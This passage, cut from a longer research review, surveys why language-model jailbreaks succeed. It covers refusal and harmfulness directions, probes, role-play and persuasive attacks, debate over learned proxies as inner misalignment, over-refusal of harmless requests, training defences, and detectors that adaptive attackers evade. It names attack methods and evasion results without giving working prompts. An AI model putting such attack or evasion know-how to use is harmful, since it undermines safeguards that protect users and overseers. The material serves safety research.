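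The researchers then designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The refusal direction is therefore not the same as the model's concept of harm.

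The two signals also differed without any steering. At the end of the user's text, harmful requests that a model accepted still tended to score as harmful, and harmless requests that it refused tended to score as harmless. Much over-refusal therefore comes from something other than mistaking a request for a harmful one, perhaps from a suspicious word.

A single refusal direction has also turned out to be too simple. Instead of averaging, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimisation program to search for directions that increase refusal when added and stop it when removed, with little effect on harmless replies. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

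r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to one another. Two directions at right angles can still interact, because later layers may combine them, so removing one can change how strongly the model represents the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that interventions on one another leave unaffected, and found more than one that controls refusal.

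In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some sets concerned crime or hate speech, and others contained questions with missing information or tasks the model cannot perform. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more detail.

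Removing directions revealed differences that had not appeared when they were added. With the safety direction removed, refusals on safety subjects collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the sets unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core but also draw on features specific to each kind. For jailbreak research, this means that a low score on a single refusal direction is an incomplete measure of whether a model is about to refuse.

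### No common signature of a successful jailbreak

If every jailbreak worked by changing the same internal feature, a probe trained to predict success on some attacks should also predict it on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 jailbreak attempts, but 35 times 300 is 10,500, and they do not explain the difference. They ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model would give a harmful answer.

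When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The data were balanced, so guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was mostly below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better on one model, a Mistral model with little safety training.

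Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, but their probes' poor transfer to new attack methods could also mean that the probes had learned to identify attack templates. Success rates varied widely between methods (on Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best 40%), so a probe could do well just by recognising the more successful templates. It would then have no basis for predicting whether a new template would succeed.

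Their interventions are better evidence that the probes had found something the model uses. They took 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak template and shifted the model's hidden representations towards what a probe associated with successful jailbreaks, which nearly doubled the attack success rate. Shifts the other way reduced harmful answers about as much as safety fine-tuning did. Nonlinear probes guided these interventions more reliably than linear ones, so a single direction may miss part of what makes a jailbreak work.

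*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that activating a model's internal representation of certain contexts lowers its refusal score.

### Harm missed, or refusal missing

Researchers can use the harmfulness direction to check whether a model still represented a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeded. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* does this with a detector that compares a prompt's hidden representation with the average representations of harmful and harmless requests. The paper tests the detector on prompts that had already jailbroken each model, and the table gives the share it still classified as harmful.

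| Model | GCG strings | Jailbreak templates | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

GCG strings almost always left the harm signal in place. Templates did too on the two Llama models, but on Qwen2 the signal was on the harmless side for nearly half of the successful template prompts. The same kind of attack can therefore work differently on different models. Persuasive rewording suppressed the harm signal more often, at least on the Llama models. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that Meta trained to detect unsafe text, caught at most 17.8% of the same persuasive prompts.

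The harm signal can fail without any jailbreak. The detector missed about 41% of the plainly worded harmful requests that Llama 3 answered and about 45% of those that Qwen2 answered.

*HARC* adds two more kinds of attack and also measures the signals during the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, a well-known persona template left the harm signal strong and suppressed the refusal signal. Requests disguised as program code suppressed both. Rewording by PAIR weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, even though these were all successful jailbreaks. The researchers do not resolve this. Given other work on refusal directions, their direction may capture only part of what decides whether the model refuses.

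The harm signal returned once the model had begun to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, the persona and PAIR jailbreaks produced signals much like those of an ordinary harmful answer, and the code attack produced a weaker one. A model can therefore fail to represent a request as harmful and still represent its own reply as harmful, after it has begun to comply. The researchers note that an attack might suppress the signal at both stages. In that case the model would treat both the request and its reply as harmless, and a defence that relies on the signal would have nothing to detect.

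The most detailed evidence concerns role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play templates and a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form. The templates reduced refusal in all four models they tested. They averaged the hidden representations of the harmful requests and of their counterparts and took the difference, first for plain requests (r) and then for the same requests inside a template (δ). The share of the original difference that survives is

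ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A ρ of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. Where role-play had overturned a refusal, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 in the later layers at the tokens of the request, but 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers just before the reply. Where the model still refused, ρ at the markers was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

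These figures fit a model that represents the harm but does not carry that information through to the point where a refusal would start. But part of the contrast comes from how it was measured. A language model processes text from left to right, so instructions that come after the request in the template could weaken the signal at the markers but can't affect the vectors for the request. The comparison between overturned and surviving refusals avoids this problem and shows a much smaller gap.

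Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to repair the signal by adding the lost difference back at the markers. This restored refusal, in some settings for every request, but they had computed the correction from the same requests they tested it on. In later tests on separate requests, they steered models away from the average effect of one part of the template. Steering away from the scenario's effect made harmful answers less common, but it also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 87.4 on Gemma 2 9B.

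*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports the same difficulty with another attack, in which the jailbreak supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a monitor using the model's representation of harm caught every harmful prompt under attack and raised no false alarms. Adding the harm direction to the model's computation was much less precise. At its best settings, this restored refusal for 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. A signal can thus separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly even when adding it to the model's computation doesn't restore refusal for the harmful ones alone.

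Taken together, these measurements give a rough sorting.

| Kind of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | Present | Harm recognised, refusal not triggered |
| Role-play and persona templates | Usually present, but missing for many prompts on Qwen2 | Mostly harm recognised, refusal not triggered |
| Supplied opening words | Present in the one small model tested | Harm recognised, refusal not triggered |
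| Persuasive rewording | Often missing on the Llamas, usually present on Qwen2 | Varies by model |
| Repeated rewording by PAIR | Weak, then strong during the reply | Harm not recognised in time |
| Requests disguised as code | Weak, then moderate during the reply | Harm not recognised in time |

"Recognised" here means only that the hidden representation falls on the harmful side of a line researchers drew using plain requests. All the models were open, and most had 7 to 14 billion parameters. None of the three studies behind most of the table measured past-tense or translated requests, so these most familiar examples of coverage gaps remain unclassified.

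### Whether models learned the wrong rule

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* is a February 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. It bases its argument on plainly harmful requests, such as asking how to make a nerve agent. The training signal for these was correct, since nobody rewarded a model for answering them. The models had read enough text to predict that people would disapprove, and companies had strong commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks. But models still answered when the language, tense or file format of a request was changed, even though anyone who understood the rule "don't help people cause serious harm" would see that the request was the same.

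The post concludes that safety training taught models narrow proxies instead of that rule. These proxies are cues that coincide with harm in the training data but not elsewhere. The post calls this inner misalignment, meaning that a model behaves as intended in training but has learned a different objective. It disputes the view that capable models will adopt simple human values by default because their training text is full of them. If that view were true, the post argues, a rule this simple should have been among the easiest to learn.

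When models refuse harmless requests that they represent as harmless, their refusals must depend on something besides harm, which supports the claim about proxies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's guess that telltale words drive many refusals also fits that claim. The post's list of tricks is dated, though, since fixed disguises such as Base64 almost never worked in Franco's tests of recent Claude models. The post responds to this objection in advance, saying that success after years of patching would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

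One commenter replied that jailbreaks show alignment is imperfect, but not how imperfect or in what circumstances. A model might have learned the right rule but apply it unreliably to odd inputs, much as a doctor who sometimes misses a diagnosis under pressure is still trying to heal people. The post argues in a footnote that this kind of ordinary robustness failure doesn't describe models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

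The measurements support that answer for some attacks but not for others. GCG strings and many role-play templates leave the harm signal intact. Persuasive rewording often removes it, in which case the model is complying with a request it represents as harmless, not disregarding harm it has detected. Even where the signal remains, wrong goals aren't the only explanation, because the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described would produce the same pattern.

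Another reply was that an assistant can do wrong because someone has deceived it. A commenter compared this to the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him he is playing a simulation. Someone objected that jailbreaks don't usually create a false belief, and wrote that we would call a person unethical if someone talked them into a murder they knew was wrong.

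A defender of the deceived-assistant view answered that many jailbreaks rely on false facts. In a well-known early example, a user claimed to miss a late grandmother who used to recite a dangerous recipe at bedtime. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do little harm. On this view, the assistant's moral judgement is sound, but it is gullible and has no way to check the story. The defender added that such a story could work only on a model that had absorbed some human morality, because otherwise the excuse would have nothing to appeal to.

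The same commenter mentioned a fact that weakens this defence. Paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak tends to make it much less effective, although a paraphrase offers the same excuse. So part of the effect must come from the wording and not from what the story leads the model to believe. (Others in the discussion read jailbreaks as a change of persona, which raises separate questions about what a refusal belongs to.)

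The role-play experiments also offer some evidence that false circumstances are not the whole explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each template into a persona, a scenario and a closing segment containing the task, rules and output instructions, and tested all eight combinations. Without the persona, adding the closing segment to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average, while adding the scenario to a closing segment raised it by 38.4 points. Adding the persona to the other two raised it by only 12.4 points. If false circumstances were the whole explanation, the scenario should have produced most of the increase without instructions about how to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite a study in which role-playing models complied even when their written reasoning acknowledged the safety risks, which is hard to explain by deception.

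### What would decide between them

Researchers could test the deceived-assistant reply directly by taking a jailbreak whose story would justify an answer if it were true, and writing a second version of similar length, tone and vocabulary in which the answer would be harmful even if every claim were true. A deceived assistant should answer the first and refuse the second. Its harm signal should drop for the first and stay high for the second, both in the prompt and during the response. If both versions work equally well, the excuse doesn't explain why the jailbreak works.

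As with coverage gaps, researchers testing for a narrow proxy would have to name the cue in advance. If they predict that a model refuses because of certain words, they could write four sets of requests, harmful and harmless, each with and without those words. The model's refusals will depend on harm if it has learned the rule, or on the words if it has learned the proxy, but a mixture is more likely. The sizes of the two effects would show how much of the model's refusal the proxy explains.

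Imperfect robustness is harder to distinguish from a wrong goal, because any proxy can also be described as the right rule with exceptions, but the pattern of errors would help. If a model has the right rule but applies it unreliably, it should err most often where the harm is unclear or the text is hard to read, and less often as it gets better at understanding such inputs. Errors that follow a harmless-looking cue, even when the harm is clear and the model understands the text, would be evidence that it has learned a proxy.

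## What further training repairs

Researchers can use a defence to study why jailbreaks work. If they change one part of a model's training and record which attacks stop working, they learn something about what the original training lacked. How much they learn depends on how far the test attacks differ from the training examples. Papers often call any success on new prompts "generalisation", which hides large differences between tests.

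### Three tests of a repair

The easiest test of further training puts new harmful requests into an attack form that appeared in that training. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed this test after Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. A harder test uses a new variant of a known form, such as a role-play story with different characters and a different plot. The hardest uses a new kind of attack, such as ciphers against a model trained only on role-play attacks.

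| New in the test | Same as in training | What a model could have learned and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful request | The attack form, sometimes the exact template | To refuse suspicious subjects in that form |
| The variant of the attack | The general kind of attack | To refuse most things that resemble role-play, for instance |
| The kind of attack | Only the fact that the request is harmful | A general rule about harm, or a habit of refusing unfamiliar inputs |

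We can tell that a model learned a general rule only if it resists a new kind of attack and still answers harmless requests in the same unfamiliar form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often failed to answer the harmless requests in Broomfield and colleagues' tests with images.

Whether an attack counts as a new kind depends on the model's training data. PAIR's rewrites often set up a fictional scenario, so they are a new kind of attack for a model trained only on plain requests, but only variants for one trained on role-play. Circuit breaking did well by this standard in Ren and colleagues' tests, where training on single-turn examples alone stopped most of their multi-turn attacks.

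### Repeating an attack until the model refuses

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, ran the hardest test with several attacks at once. They started from Llama 3.1 base models, which had only been pretrained, so they controlled which refusal examples the models saw. Their larger training set paired 5,000 plainly worded harmful requests with short refusals, and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote both the refusals and the helpful answers. The set contained no jailbreaks, so every kind of disguised request in the test was new to the models.

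They then sampled up to 128 answers to each attack and scored the model on the best one. This is best-of-N sampling, the reverse of the Best-of-N jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model. "One answer" means the software always took the most probable next token.

| Attack | Short refusals, one answer | Short refusals, best of 64 | Guided reasoning, one answer | Guided reasoning, best of 64 |
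|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Popular jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Pretended cipher with role-play | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 4.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the second and third columns that the refusal-trained model already had enough "latent" knowledge about safety from pretraining, and that refusal training failed to bring it out consistently. A short refusal is so easy to learn, they argue, that the model can rely on superficial cues.

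The sampling result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An attack apparently counts as a failure if any of the 64 answers is safe. If each answer independently had only a 2% chance of being safe, the model would still have a 73% chance of giving at least one safe answer in 64. The same arithmetic explained how Llama 2 could eventually answer a plain harmful request that it normally refused. Neither a rare refusal nor a rare answer proves whether a model has a sound understanding of harm. The judge, Llama Guard 3, may also have marked answers as safe when they were merely confused or off the subject, and such answers become more common with random sampling.

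A useful control would be to put harmless requests into the same disguises and count how often the model refuses them. If it refused them about as often as harmful requests, it would be refusing at random. If it refused them much less often, the claim about latent knowledge would be much stronger.

Training on more refusals of the same plain kind helped against one type of attack but not another. Wang and colleagues also trained the models on a smaller set, with 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of past-tense attacks was 66% with the small set and 50% with the large one, but that of the jailbreak templates rose from 31.5% to 45.5%. Harmful requests made up a smaller share of the large set (14% instead of 24%), which may explain some of the rise.

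For the theory behind the result, Wang and colleagues borrow a bound from research on how classifiers cope with unfamiliar data. Stated informally, it is

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(p_train, p_test) + λ

Here ε is the attack success rate, measured either on new attacks or on requests like those in training. The distance between those two kinds of input in the model's hidden representations is d, and λ is the error that remains whatever the model learns. Since the model rarely failed on plain requests, a high failure rate on attacks must come from d or λ. In plots of these representations, the attacks lay among ordinary helpful requests and away from plain harmful ones. After training on guided reasoning, nearly all the attacks separated from the ordinary requests.

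This is consistent with a concept flaw in which the model fails to recognize the harm. But Wang and colleagues judged the distance by eye from a flattened plot, and the bound only limits how bad the failures can be. A model also tends to represent inputs it is about to refuse differently from inputs it is about to answer, so the separation may be a result of the repair rather than its cause.

### Changing the answers and keeping the requests

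The guided-reasoning columns are better evidence, because they come from an experiment that changed only the answers to the harmful requests. GPT-4o received each request with written guidelines to work in steps, criticise its own reasoning, rate the safety of that reasoning from 0 to 1, and write a final answer that took the rating into account. Other models then discarded any response that ignored the guidelines or did not refuse. Wang and colleagues trained Llama on the remaining responses, leaving out the guidelines so that it would learn to reason this way without them. They call the method Safety Reasoning with Guidelines.

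The average success rate of the four attacks fell from 61% to 16% against the 8-billion-parameter model and from 69% to 15% against the 70-billion-parameter model. One answer from the smaller reasoning model was about as safe as the best of 64 answers from the model that had learned to give short refusals.

Gaps in the coverage of safety training can't easily explain this difference on their own. Both versions of the model started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same harmful requests, so their safety training missed the same forms of request. If those gaps alone decided which attacks work, the two versions should have failed about equally often. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that models with identical safety data were jailbroken by different prompts.

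A supporter of the coverage account could reply that a model reasoning about a disguised request often begins by stating in plain words what the user wants, and the model has learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. Broomfield and colleagues' defence worked this way. The reply is plausible, but it implies that the model already understood the disguised request. The model lacked a reliable step from understanding the request to refusing it, and training supplied that step without any examples of the disguise.

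Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the guidelines to see which ones mattered, using the smaller training set. Training on step-by-step reasoning alone cut the pretended cipher's success rate from 50% to 2.5%, but reduced that of the jailbreak templates only from 31.5% to 30%. In one example, the model wrote that the request was concerning and harmful, then answered it because the template asked for an answer. Adding self-criticism lowered the templates' success rate to 11%, but the model could still give its own draft the lowest possible safety rating and then send it to the user. When the guidelines also required the final answer to follow the rating, the templates' success rate fell to 4.5%.

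For the templates, recognising harm was not enough to make the model refuse. The largest remaining failures disappeared when training connected the model's assessment of harm to its answer, as one would expect if the flaw lay in the link between recognising harm and refusing. The pattern agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that role-play leaves a harm signal on the request but weakens it before the reply, although written reasoning doesn't directly show the hidden representations.

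It is less clear that Llama already had the knowledge before this training. A one-sentence refusal gives a model very little to learn from, whereas a page of GPT-4o's reasoning shows how to look for a user's intent, so some of the improvement may come from new knowledge in that reasoning. A comparison with training on reasoning written by Llama itself would help show how much.

The learned rule also had large exceptions. Persuasive rewording still succeeded 44% of the time against the smaller model, and PAIR, which had up to 60 attempts at each of 50 requests, succeeded on 68%. Wang and colleagues found that most of the successful PAIR attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so they added an instruction at the time of use to watch for harm in virtual situations. PAIR's success rate then fell from 68% to 14% against the smaller model and from 58% to 4% against the larger one. The same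 instruction made no difference to the smaller model that had learned short refusals, which PAIR still broke 96% of the time, so the reasoning training had made the model better at using such an instruction. However, the researchers wrote the instruction after seeing the attacks, so it is another repair of a known weakness. The earlier rates of 68% and 58% measure performance on a new kind of attack.

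The method added less to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's safety training. The success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 21% to 6%, but that of persuasive rewording fell only from 32% to 26%, or three prompts out of 50. The reasoning models did slightly better than the others on coding, mathematics and tool use. None of these tests would reveal over-refusal, and a model that has learned to look for hidden harm might well see it in an innocent question about history.

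### The same answer to a plain and a disguised request

Consistency training directly teaches a model that disguising a request should make no difference. It pairs a plain prompt with one that puts the same request inside a jailbreak, and trains the model to treat the second like the first. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions on Google's Gemma and Gemini models.

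The output version records the model's own response to the plain request and trains the model to give that response to the disguised one. The activation version works on hidden representations. It minimises the average, over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share, of

‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h₀ is the representation in the original model and h the one in the model under training. In both versions, Irpan and colleagues used only pairs in which the original model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, between 830 and 1,330 for each model.

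The table also includes ordinary fine-tuning on refusals written by an older model, which fills the same gaps in coverage without training the model to be consistent with itself. The attacks come from ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the harmless requests that look harmful come from XSTest and WildJailbreak. Higher figures are better for the harmless requests.

| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks succeed | WildguardTest attacks succeed | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
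|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 88.8% | 51.4% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Activation consistency | 72.4% | 43.2% | 89.5% | 100% |
| Output consistency | 33.7% | 20.3% | 86.0% | 92.4% |
| Older model's refusals | 3.9% | 18.7% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Activation consistency | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Output consistency | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
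| Older model's refusals | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Output consistency stopped most of the attacks on every model. It also made Gemini refuse about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests that resemble attacks to the training data would reduce these refusals, and some of their milder training settings caused fewer of them. The sets of harmless requests are small (86 and 105), so differences of a few points mean little.

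The results of training on the older model's refusals make it hard to attribute the protection to consistency itself. On the two Gemma models, this training stopped more attacks than consistency training did (far more on ClearHarm for the smaller model) but caused more over-refusal. On Gemini, it stopped fewer attacks and caused less over-refusal. Neither method is better overall, because they trade off safety and helpfulness differently. Most of the protection could come from showing the model refusals of disguised requests.

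The results also don't show how far the protection extends. The test set included both jailbreaks seen in training and new ones, and the success rates combine the two. Jailbreaks succeeded only 2.9% of the time overall, so the rate for unfamiliar ones must also have been low unless they were a small part of the test set. But the results don't distinguish new variants of known jailbreaks from new kinds of jailbreak.

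If jailbreaks worked only through flawed concepts, by changing how the model represents a request, then the activation version should have been the stronger repair, because it brings the representations back together. It was usually the weaker one, but it could only act on the tokens at the end of the prompt, so it may have left much of the disguise's effect in place. In a related experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, output training on Gemma 3 4B made the answers more alike but moved the paired representations further apart. A model can evidently learn to behave consistently without representing the two prompts similarly.

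### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The output version of consistency training uses responses recorded before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained on such a fixed set tends to memorise its surface features. In their method, the model writes a fresh reply to the disguised request at every step, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores each token. For the token y_t, the difference is

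δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | earlier tokens, disguised request) − log π_T(y_t | earlier tokens, plain request)

where π_θ is the model in training and π_T the frozen copy. If the model has started to comply, the copy gives those words a low probability, the difference is large and positive, and training makes the words less likely. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' self-distillation uses a frozen teacher in much the same way.

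Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests wrapped in role-play and invented scenarios, and tested on 100 others wrapped the same way. Both methods passed this test, the easiest of the three. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model separately. The attacker had up to 40 attempts per request and could read the replies and scores from its earlier attempts in the same session.

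| Model and training | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Mathematics score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, none | 31.6% | 95% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Recorded responses | 0% | 16.9% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Fresh responses | 0% | 0% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, none | 37.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Recorded responses | 4.1% | 12.0% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Fresh responses | 0% | 1.2% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
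| gpt-oss-20b, none | 36.2% | 94% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| Recorded responses | 0% | 0% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| Fresh responses | 1.1% | 0% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The two methods look almost the same against fixed attacks. They differ against the adaptive attacker on the Qwen models, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's text gives lower rates for recorded responses (about 12% and 4%) than its table does. The rates for fresh responses are close to zero throughout.

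Recorded responses gave gpt-oss-20b a perfect defence, but it is worthless because the model could no longer do mathematics or follow instructions. Fresh responses preserved far more of that model's ability. They did not do so for Qwen3 8B, which lost more than 20 points in mathematics and 19 on a hard science test, so "minimal" in the title doesn't describe every case. Han and colleagues note that recorded responses made gpt-oss-20b over-refuse much more, but they give no over-refusal rates for the jailbreak experiments, which makes a near-zero attack rate hard to interpret.

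The adaptive attacker started from role-play examples like those in the defenders' training data, so most of the attacks it found were probably new variants of those examples. The experiment included no ciphers, translations or optimised strings. An attacker that learns from partial successes also learns little when nearly every attempt scores zero, and one that started with a different kind of attack might have got further. The natural next step is to test the same trained models on past-tense and encoded requests, both harmful and harmless, without further training.

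### When the attacker knows the defence

Resisting a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a model has learned a general rule, as results for circuit breakers and latent adversarial training illustrate. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, no attack succeeded against either defence more than 4% of the time. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* reports that an attacking model, after one round of training, succeeded 73% of the time against a model with circuit breakers and 57% of the time against one with latent adversarial training. Hu and colleagues' sampled prompts had already broken both defences. These studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

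To prepare the attacking model, the researchers had GPT-4o extract the main ideas from a large collection of papers on jailbreaks. They then trained the attacker and a defender against each other, so that the defender would meet strategies nobody had written down for it. This training will help most if future attacks largely recombine known techniques, because enough combinations would then cover much of what is to come. A fair test could use attacks published before a cut-off date for training and later attacks for testing. It would also need harmless requests written in the same forms as the later attacks.

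Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from synthetic examples, are a prominent case. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares defences and lists these classifiers as able to handle both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, tolerant of harmless questions that contain alarming words, and expensive to train. Those are yes-or-no entries, not measured rates. A classifier can catch a jailbreak without any change in the model's own refusals, so its success is little evidence of what safety training taught the model. The classifier's own training data may also have coverage gaps.

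Other detectors read the model's hidden representations, and Zhang and colleagues tested several against an attacker with full access to both the model and the detector. One of them, HiddenDetect, compares a prompt's representation with a refusal direction at selected layers. The researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, and then optimised attacks both to jailbreak the model and to avoid detection. They measured the share that managed both:

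evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − share of attacks detected)

An attacker who knows which signal a detector uses can suppress that signal and still get a harmful answer. The success rate was 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Few outsiders have that much access to a commercial model, so these rates describe a worst case.

*Steering Beyond the Support* similarly argues that defences that steer a model's representations towards refusal fail on unseen jailbreaks because they learn from a fixed set. It proposes simulating the internal effects of a jailbreak instead, without knowledge of any particular strategy.

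Zhang and colleagues' own detector isn't trained on jailbreaks either, so every attack is new to it. As a prompt passes through the model's layers, the detector records how close it stays to a reference set of harmless prompts, then flags prompts whose path looks unusual. On Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. On Vicuna, it still caught 85% of attacks that the researchers had optimised against it, though an outsider with more time might design better ones.

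In early layers, the model's representations of jailbreak prompts were close to those of plain harmful requests, and in later layers they moved towards those of harmless ones. If that holds for newer models, the information needed for a refusal is often present in the early layers, even for kinds of attack that safety training did not include.

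## Whether refusals leave a learned capability reachable

Further training can stop many attacks, but if it leaves the underlying capability in place, some prompt may still elicit it. According to this reachability argument, broader safety training and more accurate learned concepts make jailbreaks harder to find but never rule them out.

### From internet text to a jailbreak

The argument starts with the pretraining data. Internet text contains instructions for harmful acts, along with posts and stories by or about people who would gladly supply them. A model that predicts all this text well has to be able to continue the harmful parts too. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, put a bound on this. If a share s of the prompts behind the training text concern harmful subjects, then on average

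error on harmful prompts ≤ (training error + ϱ) / s

where ϱ is a term that shrinks as the data grow. Since the error can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound is only informative when the numerator is smaller than s. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a total error of 0.001 guarantees an error of at most 0.1 on the harmful ones. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the same total guarantees nothing. The bound therefore covers common kinds of harmful text much better than rare technical knowledge, and developers can weaken this step further by filtering the pretraining data.

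Safety training then makes harmful continuations less likely. Su and colleagues explain why a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, doesn't remove them. It rewards answers that people prefer but also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier self, so that it doesn't end up giving everyone the same useless reply. For a reward r and a penalty of weight κ, the best possible solution has the form

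new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/κ)

An answer that had a nonzero probability before training still has one afterwards. If the reward for a refusal is 2 points higher than for a harmful answer and κ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal by e^(−20), or about two billionths.

Finally, context can raise the probability of the suppressed continuation again. Language models adjust their predictions to the text they are given, so the same question gets one kind of continuation in a school textbook and another in a crime novel. A jailbreak would be a context that makes the suppressed continuation likely. This explanation does not depend on whether the model learned the right rule or a narrow proxy for harm.

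### A model as a mixture of behaviours

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a formal version of the last step. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. They write B_P(s) for the average score of the next sentence that model P produces after the prompt s.

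They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. One can always write a model this way, for example by sorting the sources of its training text into two groups. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the ill-behaved component a new weight:

w(s) = αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)]

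A prompt that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊ raises this weight, even if α was tiny.

The theorem needs two further conditions. The first is distinguishability. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if, for text of any length that P₋ has generated,

average of log [P₋(next sentence | text so far) / P₊(next sentence | text so far)] > β

Evidence measured with natural logarithms is in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Each further sentence of ill-behaved text must add, on average, more than β nats of evidence for the ill-behaved component. P₋ must also have an average score of γ or lower after every possible prompt, where γ is negative.

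Under these conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt s with

B_P(s) < γ + ε

and that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences.

### A worked example

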